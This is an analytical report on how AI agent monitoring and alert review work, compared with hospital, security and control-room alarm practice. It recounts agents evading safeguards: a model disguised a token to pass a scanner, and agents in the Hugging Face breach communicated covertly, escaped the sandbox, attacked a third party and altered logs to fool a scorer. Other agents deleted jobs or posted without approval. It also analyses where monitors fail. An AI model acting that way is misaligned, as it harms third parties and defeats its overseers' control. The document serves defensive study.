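Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in real use by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used only accounts whose owners had agreed to let it use their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session separately on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 out of 10 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

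The agent did harm of at least that severity without an explicit request in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap remained at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm in all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto-mode sessions. The percentages would then mean 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful auto-mode sessions. Auto mode would have a higher overall rate of harm if the systems flagged its sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones. They might flag auto-mode sessions somewhat more often because auto mode allows longer runs, which give the systems more to flag. Anthropic doesn't publish the flagging rates.

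Users also chose which mode to use. Developers might keep manual approval for work on live systems, where mistakes do more damage, and use auto mode for safer projects. That would make manual approval look worse than it is. But if auto-mode sessions are longer, each one has more chances to go wrong, so the difference per action could be larger than the difference per session.

A person may not have approved every harmful command counted under "manual approval", either. Many users have rules that let any Python program run without review, and auto mode suspends those rules. Some of the gap between the two modes could therefore come from commands that no one reviewed. This hardly matters for Anthropic's choice of a default setting, because people do use manual mode with such rules, but it weakens the comparison as evidence about human reviewers.

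Random grading errors would probably not explain the gap. If the grading model wrongly found serious harm in 2% of harmless sessions and caught all the real cases, the true rates would be about 4.4% and 0.4%, a wider ratio than the published one. Errors that the grading model shares with auto mode's classifier are more worrying. The classifier is also a language model, and most of the misses that Anthropic examined earlier occurred because it wrongly decided that the user had consented. A grading model that made the same mistake would accept the actions that the classifier had let through, and so undercount harm in auto mode.

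The result agrees with the experiment on testers, which avoided the problem of people choosing their own mode. Together they make it likely that auto mode prevents more harm than approvals as most people give them, but how much more in real use is uncertain.

Anthropic also reports that at Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions include an action that auto mode blocked, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But false alarms alone could produce that figure. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, 10% of sessions would include a block if each had about 26 checked actions and none was dangerous.

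### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes how OpenAI monitors the coding agents its staff use. A monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reads each session within 30 minutes of its end, including the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. It gives any suspicious behaviour a category and a severity level, and passes these cases to people. Less than 0.1% of the traffic, mostly from unusual or local setups, is not monitored.

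In five months, the monitor read tens of millions of trajectories and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity. No real session triggered an alert at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. The rate of moderate alerts was at most one per 10,000 trajectories, even if the total was only ten million. The rate for ordinary work was lower, because many of the alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system.

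Even if every one of those alerts had been false, the false-alarm rate at that severity would be about 0.01% per run, compared with 0.1% per action in Setting B. OpenAI's figure shows that a monitor can cover a very large volume of work without giving reviewers more alerts than they can handle. The figure doesn't measure how many failures the monitor misses, since any monitor would produce few alerts at a strict enough threshold.

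The absence of top-level alerts is hard to interpret for the same reason. If the monitor detects every case of scheming, finding none in ten million trajectories means the true rate is probably below one in three million. If it detects one case in ten, that limit rises to about one in 330,000, and if it detects none, the result puts no limit on the rate.

OpenAI offers one check on recall. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, along with others they had not. But employees report only what they notice, and those incidents may also be easy for a monitor to catch. Suppose 20 of 100 incidents visibly broke something, and employees reported ten of those. If the monitor caught all 20 visible incidents and 20 of the other 80, it would have caught everything the employees reported and 30 incidents they did not, but its recall would be only 40%.

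The number of reports matters too. If employees had reported five incidents, and those were a random sample, recall could still be as low as 55% at 95% confidence. With 30 reports, the lower limit would be about 90%. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure the monitor's miss rate on real traffic. Its latest monitor caught every case in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI says the test was easier than real use in several ways.

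Critics asked whether a model that had begun to scheme would report another copy of itself. One of the system's developers agreed this was a concern but argued that OpenAI's strongest models are the best monitors for now, partly because most of the misbehaviour they find comes from an obsession with completing the task. The developer added that several monitors, including older models, check every trajectory. Another objection was that employee reports are a weak test. The reply was that an agent would have to devise its own way of evading the monitor, and that the monitor should be able to see this planning in the agent's reasoning.

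That reply is reasonable for deliberate evasion, as long as agents keep reasoning openly. It is weaker for honest mistakes, because an agent that wrongly believes it is deleting its own files will leave nothing suspicious in its reasoning.

### When a new model changed the picture

A few months later, OpenAI gave some staff access to a model that could work on one problem for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's tests before deployment had missed. In one, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when the program ran. It explained in its comments and reasoning that it was doing this to get round the scanner. This supports the developer's point about readable reasoning, but it also shows how quickly a reassuring record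 can go out of date, because the five months of monitoring had measured how often earlier models misbehaved.

Reviewing a session within 30 minutes of its end also has limited use when the session lasts for days. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that follows the whole trajectory as it develops. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may resume the work if the alarm is false.

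OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI rated all the remaining misses as low severity. One miss was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its server. The command timed out before it took effect, so the low rating may be partly due to luck.

The first version of these safeguards was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since tuned them to interrupt people less. OpenAI says the tuning did not weaken the safeguards, but it gives no counts of alerts or missed failures from before and after the change.

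### Coverage and review at Anthropic

Anthropic monitors some of its internal traffic fully and samples the rest. A security blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), summarises the rates from the company's own document:

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share monitored |
|---|---|---:|
| Extended reasoning by agents in common agent software | Output only | 100% |
| Extended reasoning with signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
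| Consequential tool calls by common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | about 0.02% |

A single harmful call in the fourth group has a one in 500 chance of reaching the monitor, so even a monitor with perfect recall would miss nearly all such calls. According to the post, that group included all the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models.

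Another incident went unmonitored because Anthropic did not log the AI use of the employee involved. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. That agent started other agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent that deleted them meant to delete only its own, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

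By the end of August, Anthropic had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its most advanced models. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its earlier work had overlooked evaluations, particularly those run by outside organisations. OpenAI's agents were also in an evaluation when they attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July.

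People at Anthropic review about 50 cases a week, or about seven a day. OpenAI's 1,000 moderate alerts in five months come to about the same daily number. If each took half an hour to review, one person could handle either company's load. Neither company reports how long its reviews take or what share of these alerts turn out to be real.

OpenAI also uses AI to prepare some cases for its reviewers. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that when security software reports unusual behaviour by Codex on an employee's computer, another agent reads the logs to find out what the user had asked for and what Codex did. The security team then reviews the agent's analysis. This should save time, but if the agent explains away a real problem, the reviewer starts from the wrong conclusion.

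Anthropic's checks on its training environments provide a rare record of expert reviewers getting alerts wrong. These environments are the tasks it trains models on, and a flawed one can reward cheating. Automated monitors flagged suspect environments, and people decided what to do about them. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. It later found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer.

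Anthropic doesn't say how many flags were dismissed, or whether this was because of workload, loose criteria or the monitors' record of false alarms. It froze changes to its environments for about a month. In that time it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, and it reinstated them only after fixing them. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, which should keep more flawed environments out of training but will probably also delay more good ones.

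## Evidence from hospitals, security teams and control rooms

Anthropic did not publish how many correct flags its reviewers dismissed. Hospitals have fuller records because a bedside monitor can store each alarm with the patient's heartbeat, which lets experts check later whether the alarm was real. Security teams have also struggled with false alarms for decades, and industrial control rooms have standards for how many alarms one person should have to handle.

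### Bedside alarms

Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm in five intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, in March 2013 (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). The 77 beds produced 2,558,760 alarms in 31 days. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. A nurse looking after two of these beds would hear about 16 an hour.

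Four nurse scientists then judged all 12,671 alarms of six kinds that warn of abnormal heart rhythms:

| Alarm | Hospital's priority | Number | False |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| No heartbeat (asystole) | Crisis | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular fibrillation | Crisis | 158 | 32% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | Crisis | 3,861 | 87% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | Warning | 4,361 | 95% |
| Pause in heartbeat | Warning | 2,239 | 88% |
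| Ventricular bradycardia | Warning | 1,260 | 97% |

Overall, 88.8% of these alarms were false, so precision was about 11%. The miss rate is unknown because the researchers examined only the moments when an alarm went off. One patient, whose heart gave a weak electrical signal at most of the electrodes, accounted for 45% of the alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were too.

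Many of the true alarms needed no response. Ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers, calls for drug treatment only if it lasts at least 30 seconds. Excluding 334 episodes in one patient whose implanted device stopped each of them, only 12 of about 3,500 ventricular tachycardia alarms were for episodes that lasted that long. All 12 were life-threatening. This precision, one in 290, is lower than setting A's 0.9%, but no hospital would want to miss those 12 episodes.

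A few badly chosen settings caused many of the alarms. One patient had a permanently irregular heartbeat that averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, just above the alarm limit of 130. Nobody adjusted the settings, and over six days the monitor raised 15,296 alarms for the irregular rhythm and 15,433 for the high rate. If all of them sounded, they made up about 8% of the audible alarms in the five units. Most of an agent's false alarms can also come from a few tasks or tools, so an operator should look for those before changing the threshold for every agent.

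### Whether false alarms slow nurses down

Drew and colleagues describe a death, widely reported in 2010, in which a patient's monitor raised several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody on the unit remembered hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. This case shows that the danger is real, but a single case can't show how common it is.

The general evidence on alarm fatigue is weaker than hospitals' concern about it might suggest. According to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, researchers generally accept that more alarms cause more fatigue, but they lack evidence on how strong the effect is and have no agreed way to measure it. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* cites earlier work in which the number of false and nuisance alarms strongly affected response times.

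The same study measured how intensive care nurses responded to alarms before and after they received a manual on handling them. An effective response meant checking the alarm and then dealing with its cause or telling a doctor. The share of effective responses rose from 38.9% to 46.9%, though a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. In more than half of cases, nurses still silenced the alarm, ignored it, switched it off or responded late.

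Some of those responses may have been sensible. Toothbrushing can look like a dangerous heart rhythm on a monitor, so a nurse who can see the patient brushing his teeth loses nothing by silencing the alarm. People in laboratory experiments also answer fewer alarms when most are false, but they usually can't check an alarm by looking at a patient. Someone reviewing an AI agent's actions is often in a similar position to these volunteers, because most of what the reviewer knows about the case may come from the monitor.

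### Overridden drug warnings

Warnings in prescribing software are more like an agent's permission prompts than bedside alarms are, because they interrupt someone who is about to act. Doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug interaction warnings in 2020, according to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023). Prescribers observed on three cardiology wards in England overrode 69% of 199 alerts, according to *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (Bell, Garfield and colleagues, 2018).

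An override doesn't always mean the doctor ignored the warning. The two most common reasons doctors gave at the Saudi hospital were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) and that they would adjust the dose as recommended (27%). If those reasons were accurate, doctors followed the advice in about 60% of overrides, although some may have picked a convenient reason from the list. Approval counts for AI agents would likewise include developers who approve a command and then check the result.

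Accepting an alert isn't always right either. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* examined 382 alerts, of which doctors had overridden 200 and accepted 182. Only 28 of the 382 were clinically relevant, so at least 154 of the 182 accepted alerts (85%) were irrelevant. The researchers chose 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the relevant share of all alerts was probably higher. But a hospital that told its doctors to override less would make them follow more bad advice, and an operator who rewarded reviewers for refusing more of an agent's requests would make them refuse more acceptable ones.

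### Why security analysts call correct alerts false

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for intrusions. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 people who work in these centres and interviewed 21 from seven centres, most of them British. The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate. One survey respondent reported finding one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, and another reported 50 in every 200. Fourteen of the 20 agreed that their tools often raise false alarms, but an earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues found that analysts did not consider false positives a significant problem.

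Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "false". Analysts distinguish a false alarm, where nothing relevant to security happened, from a "benign trigger", where the rule detected what it was written to detect but the activity was legitimate. For example, a rule may flag outdated versions of Java, which attackers can exploit. Many companies knowingly keep old versions because other software needs them, so the rule fires constantly even though it is working as intended. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the alarms behind the 99% figure were benign triggers.

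The two kinds need different remedies. In an invented example, 1,000 alerts include 10 real attacks, 90 mistakes by the detector and 900 benign triggers. A perfect detector would remove the 90 mistakes but raise precision only from 1% to 1.1%. If the company instead gave the system enough information to recognise nine in ten of the benign triggers, precision would rise to 5.3%. A higher threshold would not help much, because a benign trigger can look exactly like an attack and get the same score.

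The missing information is often about the business. One team investigated a large flow of data to another company before learning that its client had just bought that company. Another analyst was misled when a client's network went quiet on Fridays, which were outside the client's working hours. In a third case, a surge of unusual traffic came from a new security tool that colleagues had installed without telling anyone. An agent monitor needs the same kind of facts, such as who owns a job and which changes a team has planned. Auto mode lacked some of these facts when it failed to tell similar jobs apart in Ji and colleagues' test.

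Exceptions for harmless triggers can also hide real attacks. One security team's client sells a type of table whose name matches a command for deleting database tables, so each sale sets off an alarm for a database attack. The team can't switch the rule off, because a real attack might use the same words. An exception for alarms about outdated Java would hide an intruder who got in through the outdated software. A narrow exception, such as one for sales messages from a single server, would hide fewer attacks.

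Larger records show that most alerts have little to do with successful attacks. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, collected 115 million alerts from one centre over four years, or about 79,000 a day. Yang's (2024) presentation of the research listed 227 reports of true attacks over twenty years. Even if all 227 had come from the four years of alerts, there would have been about 500,000 alerts per report. This ratio doesn't measure precision, because one attack can set off many alerts and a failed attack can still deserve one.

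Companies that sell monitoring have reasons to raise too many alarms. Analysts at outside security firms told Alahmadi and colleagues that they passed on anything suspicious because they feared fines or looking incompetent if they failed to report something. The client then pays for the extra investigation. An operator that buys a monitor for its agents could face the same problem if the contract penalises misses but not false alarms.

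Distrust can also lead a team to disable automatic blocking. Before the 2013 theft of credit card data from the retailer Target, a detection tool flagged the malware. Analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to a team in Minneapolis, which took no action. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had turned that feature off. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that staff may have doubted the alarm, and say that most centres avoid automatic responses because false alarms could disrupt the business.

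Vendors' surveys are a weaker source. Security Magazine summarises one from 2022 in which 79% of respondents had more than 500 open cloud security alerts on a typical day, and 62% said that alert fatigue had contributed to staff turnover. The turnover figure relies on respondents' impressions of why colleagues left, and a vendor whose product promises fewer, better alerts benefits from a high figure. The survey also found that companies with ten or more security tools were more likely to get over 1,000 alerts a day than those with five or fewer. Larger companies probably have more tools and more to protect, so this doesn't show that cutting tools would reduce alerts.

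### Limits on alarms per operator

Oil refineries, chemical plants and similar sites have three main guides to managing alarms. The International Society of Automation publishes the standard ISA-18.2. IEC 62682 is an international standard, and its second edition is IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022). EEMUA (2024), an association of industrial equipment users, publishes the third guide, Publication 191, now in its fourth edition.

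IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, draws on ISA-18.2 and EEMUA to define an alarm as a signal to the operator that a problem requires action. If there is nothing for the operator to do, the event can go in a log instead. Many of the hospital's alarms would not meet this definition. Accelerated ventricular rhythm needs no treatment, yet it set off 4,361 audible alarms in a month. The manufacturer had set this alarm to appear as silent text, but the hospital had made it audible.

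The same test would remove many alerts about agents, such as "The agent behaved unusually", which gives a reviewer nothing definite to do. A reviewer can act on "The agent is about to email customer records to an outside address. Check that the customer asked for this, and cancel the email if not." Writing down the response in advance also shows whether the reviewer has the access and time to carry it out.

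The guides also limit the number of alarms. The control-systems company Emerson gives these typical figures for one operator:

| Measure | Target | Action needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alarms per hour, on average | under 12 | over 18 |
| Ten-minute periods with more than 10 alarms | under 1% | over 5% |
| Share of alarms from the ten most frequent | 1% to 5% | over 20% |
| Alarms active for more than a day | under 5 | over 5 |

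More than ten alarms in ten minutes counts as an "alarm flood", which ends only when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. According to the magazine Chemical Engineering, plants often copy such targets directly from guides. Process Engineering's *Less equals more plant safety and efficiency* gives a stricter limit of six alarms an hour.

The stricter limit of six alerts an hour is probably better for people who review agents. If each alert takes five minutes, six an hour would fill half of a reviewer's time, while 12 would fill all of it and the queue would keep growing. Setting B produces about 4.5 alerts an hour if they are spread evenly over the day, which one reviewer on duty could handle. Setting A produces 42 an hour, which would need seven reviewers on duty at all times.

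These limits measure workload, so a plant can meet them and still lack an important alarm. An operator under pressure to get down to six alarms an hour could switch off the noisiest rule, which might be the only one that catches a particular failure.

### The altitude warning at Guam

Air traffic controllers on the US island of Guam had a system that warned them when an aircraft flew too low, so that they could alert the pilots. The system gave many needless warnings, so staff limited it to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out, which switched it off almost everywhere. *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), from the US accident investigation agency NTSB, records that staff reportedly meant this to be temporary, until they found a better solution, but did not document the agreement. The change took effect in February 1995. Inspectors noted that July that the warning was switched off,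 but new software in 1996 kept the setting.

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 hit a hill about three miles from the airport, and 228 of the 254 people on board died. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2000) lists errors by the crew as the probable cause and the disabled warning as a contributing factor. According to the investigators' findings, published by the US aviation regulator (FAA, 2022), the warning would have sounded about 64 seconds before impact. That would have given the controllers time to alert the crew and the crew time to climb.

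The warning might still have failed. The controller had stopped monitoring the flight and did not notice a low-altitude alert that appeared on a different display for about six seconds before the crash. In the cockpit, the captain did not react properly to an automatic height callout or to the first officer's call to abandon the landing. But the disabled system would have given a much earlier warning, with a sound as well as a visual signal.

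Seventeen days after the crash, the FAA had the system fully working again with adjusted settings. It still produced about 18 nuisance alarms a day, which is less than one an hour and well within the limits for control rooms. Staff could perhaps have found a tolerable setting years earlier. The FAA also checked the system at all 193 sites that had it and flew test aircraft at 23. In Florence, South Carolina, a test flight revealed an area where the warning was off without anyone knowing.

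Agent operators create similar gaps when they silence a noisy rule or permanently allow a type of command. Recording who made each exception and giving it an expiry date would have addressed the first failure at Guam, where a temporary change became permanent. Planted test actions would serve the same purpose as the test flights, because they reveal gaps that the records omit.

### Which remedies reduce the load safely

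The case for removing an alarm is strongest when it never leads to action. Drew and colleagues found that none of the accelerated ventricular rhythm alarms they examined was associated with a cardiac or respiratory arrest. Silencing that type of alarm would have removed about a third of the alarms they judged. But only 17 patients had an arrest in the month they studied, so the true share of arrests that follow such an alarm could still be as high as about 16%.

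A short delay before alarms sound can prevent those that would soon stop on their own. In one 16-bed unit, monitors raised 6,196 alarms about a part of the heart signal that can reveal a poor blood supply. Of these, 91% ended within a minute, and doctors generally look for a change that lasts at least that long. A one-minute delay would have prevented those alarms and made the rest sound a minute later. Drew and colleagues recommend adjustable delays, but they only calculated how long the alarms lasted and did not test a delay on patients. An agent that takes a step every 30 seconds would take two more steps during a one-minute delay, so a delay suits a warning about rising costs much better than one about deleted files.

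Ranking alarms doesn't reduce their number, but it helps people open the important ones first. The San Francisco hospital gave its three most dangerous heart rhythms "crisis" priority, yet 82% of those alarms were false, compared with 93% for the other three kinds. The hospital had ranked alarms by how serious the problem would be, which reveals little about whether the problem is real. An operator who ranks alerts about agents needs to consider how serious the problem would be, how likely it is to be real, and how much harm a review can still prevent.

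Grouping works well for repeated alerts. Drew and colleagues suggest sounding an alarm for an irregular heartbeat only when it starts and when it stops, which would have spared the nurses most of the 15,296 alarms from one patient. An operator could combine 40 alerts about password resets into one. But the group could hide an action unlike the rest, such as a reset of an administrator's password, so it should include only actions with the same kind of target.

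Security teams also combine alerts from different tools and raise an alarm only when several signs occur together. Analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues that they trust these combined alarms more, particularly when they wrote the rules themselves, but their trust doesn't show how many attacks the alarms miss. Requiring several signs can cause misses, because an attack that shows only one raises no alarm.

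Adding context is more promising because it can reduce both false alarms and misses. In San Francisco, the experts could judge 94% of the alarms using only the seven electrical signals that the monitor already collected. Drew and colleagues argue that the alarm software should use all seven too, because a movement that distorts six signals may leave the seventh clear. Better use of existing settings would also help, since staff had turned on the pacemaker mode for only a third of the patients with pacemakers. In prescribing, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes a way to find false alerts by searching patients' records for signs that they have already taken a drug without harm, though a mistake in the record could silence a real warning.

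Context also includes the stage of the work. CSB's *Gas Well Blowout and Fire at Pryor Trust Well 1H-9* (2019), by the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, describes a fatal blowout in Oklahoma in 2018. Both drillers had turned off the entire alarm system, and the agency thought nuisance alarms were the likely reason. CSB's later *Status Change Summary* notes that the drillers' actual reasons are unknown. It also reports that the drilling industry has since published guidelines that include different alarms for different stages of work. A monitor could likewise treat deleting a database as normal while an agent clears up a test environment and as an emergency at any other time, as long as the agent can't choose which stage the monitor assumes.

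Automated triage, in which software dismisses some alerts before a person sees them, has the best measurements, but they come from AI agents rather than hospitals, security teams or control rooms. Auto mode's second stage removed about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, a larger cut than any other remedy here, but it also let through more of the dangerous actions. There is weaker evidence that giving a classifier more context reduces the number of alerts people must review. Anthropic reported fewer misses after giving its classifier more facts, but did not report the change in false alarms.

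### Where agents differ

An AI agent might learn what its monitor misses if it can read the monitor's rules or if training rewards it for avoiding alerts. One of OpenAI's models has already disguised an access token to get it past a scanner. Security teams are therefore a better guide than hospitals to deliberate evasion, because attackers also adapt to monitoring and a patient's heart does not. Bedside alarms are a closer match for honest mistakes, such as deleting the wrong folder.

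Agents can also act faster than people respond. The 64 seconds at Guam would have been enough for a controller and a pilot to respond, but an agent might take two steps in that time, and a single command can delete a database in less than a second. However, software can hold an agent's next action until someone has reviewed it, which is not possible with a patient's heart or an aeroplane on its final approach. A slow response is therefore less dangerous when monitoring agents, if the monitor flags the action before it happens.

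Operators of AI agents know much less than hospitals about how often harm occurs. In San Francisco, 17 of 461 patients had an arrest, which a hospital is unlikely to overlook. An agent that approves a bad loan or leaks a customer's records may leave no visible sign for months. Hospitals can also measure their alarms' precision more reliably than operators can. Experts who judged the same heart alarms agreed 95% of the time, but it can be much harder to establish whether a user authorised an agent's action.

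## Incident reports and surveys of operators

When an agent's failure becomes public, the company responsible sometimes publishes what its monitors flagged, what its staff decided and how long they took. The fullest account so far describes how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. OpenAI had several warnings beforehand, but its staff acted on only some of them.

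### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Most of the agents involved were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the test on a closed network with some of its usual safeguards switched off, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. It meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. But during training in May, agents had already begun leaving each other messages on a shared server, and some had reached the internet. OpenAI published a technical report in August that gives these dates:

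| Date (2026) | What staff or tools noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A security tool reported unusual scanning inside the research network | On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run need not stop |
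| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the shared server, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | Staff rebuilt the server and closed the routes they knew about, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 8 to 13 July | No alert | Agents reached the internet again on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
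| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach the next day |

The response on 19 July was also slow compared with the agents. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents took control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that these included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An agent with such credentials could perhaps interfere with the monitoring.

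Almost everything known about these warnings comes from OpenAI. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research independently investigated the agents' behaviour, but only from 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, notes that OpenAI chose those dates. That period begins after the alerts of 27 June and 5 July and ends before the alert of 19 July, so nobody outside the company has published a check of how staff handled those alerts.

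### Three different failures

On 27 June, the monitoring tool raised a correct alert. The responders found its source and established that agents were using the shared server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff wrongly let the run continue, and OpenAI doesn't explain why. The scanning may have looked like a legitimate part of the test, because ExploitGym asks agents to attack computers.

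Stopping that one run might not have prevented the breach. The model that did most of the damage had picked up its habits during training. Despite the fixes made on 5 and 6 July, its agents were back on the internet within about a day of testing resuming and had a new message board later the same day.

By 5 July, the problem was that information had not reached the people in charge. The team that saw the message board in May and the responders of 27 June knew that agents were communicating, but the leaders who handled the July alert did not. They treated the event mainly as a break-in to one server, and rebuilding the server happened to erase the messages. If they had known that agents in separate tests were sharing what they learned, they might have asked whether rebuilding the server was enough.

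OpenAI received no alert from 8 July until 19 July. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI explains that it had monitors that read models' reasoning and used them on many training runs and most internal coding agents, but did not run them on these evaluations. A lower alert threshold or more reviewers would therefore have made no difference. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI learned of its agents' part in the breach only about a week after it happened.

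The evidence doesn't support citing this incident as an example of alert fatigue. OpenAI does not attribute any of the failures to the number of alerts or to tired staff, and it does not publish how many alerts the on-call staff received in June or how many were false. Its closest reference to alert fatigue is a call for "higher-fidelity signals", which could mean fewer false alarms or more detailed evidence. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its staff handled the early warnings, so it may yet publish a fuller explanation.

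### Would OpenAI's other monitors have caught it?

OpenAI says the reasoning monitors it runs now would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents were often frank in their reasoning. One wrote that it was attacking a third party with a leaked credential and that this was arguably unauthorised. Agents also worked hard to alter the logs of their own actions to fool the test's automated scorer, but OpenAI found no case where this changed the logs that its monitors read.

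However, OpenAI had used its investigation to make the monitor better at recognising the kinds of behaviour in this incident, so the result is weak evidence of how the monitor would handle a new kind of failure. OpenAI also doesn't report how many harmless runs the improved monitor would have flagged.

OpenAI also tested auto-review, the model that approves or rejects Codex's requests to act outside its sandbox, on records of the incident. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run that OpenAI tried. OpenAI gives no percentage, doesn't explain how it chose the runs, and doesn't report a false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate matters more here than in ordinary coding, because an agent in a hacking test is allowed to do many things that look dangerous. A reviewer that flagged those too would have made the test impossible to run.

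A reviewer that catches most dangerous actions could still have failed to block the attack, which involved about 700 agents, according to Forlini. Suppose an attack takes three dangerous actions and the reviewer has an independent 80% chance of flagging each one. Each agent then has a 0.8% chance of getting all three past the reviewer, so five or six of the 700 would succeed, and they could tell the others how. But the other 694 or so would each have set off at least one alert. Even a mediocre monitor would therefore reveal the attack almost immediately, provided that its alerts went to someone who could stop the whole test. A monitor that only blocked single actions and let agents try again would be much less useful.

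Better instructions might have done more than either monitor, at almost no cost. OpenAI wrote a new test of how readily a model attacks systems outside its task. In early results, the rate of these attacks fell by more than 99% when the model ran with the software and instructions OpenAI gives customers, instead of the shorter, generic instructions it uses for research models.

The incident also suggests that operators could use an inexpensive first check: looking more closely at any agent that has been stuck for a long time, though most stuck agents are probably harmless. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. Agents also used the board more when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

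### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluations. For its newer Astra models, it also requires them in all other work with tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of any worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If responders cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to end an evaluation automatically when nobody answers.

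On 27 June the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Under the new 30-minute rule, a run stops unless someone can show that the alert is false. On 19 July, the rule would have paused the tests by about 12:33, two hours before agents read the stored secrets, if OpenAI had treated that alert as severe and paged someone at once.

Many agents working at once can still do a lot in half an hour. At 30 seconds a step, 700 agents would take 42,000 steps before the deadline. The rule also means that a false alarm can halt an expensive experiment as well as take up a responder's time. OpenAI says it is using significantly more computing for monitoring, but it doesn't publish the amount or the number of needless pauses, so outsiders can't tell how much the extra safety costs.

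Other changes address the lost warnings. OpenAI is writing down which kinds of behaviour staff must report, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. It is also adding tripwires and automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work. These could reveal a gap in coverage before an agent finds it, much as test flights revealed one after the Guam crash.

### Bad advice at Meta

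In March 2026, an engineer at Meta asked an internal agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on a company forum. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, as The Information first reported from an internal incident report. An employee followed the wrong advice, and for almost two hours Meta staff could see company and user data they had no permission to see.

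Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. A spokesperson said nobody had mishandled user data, and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* adds that there was no evidence that anyone exploited the access.

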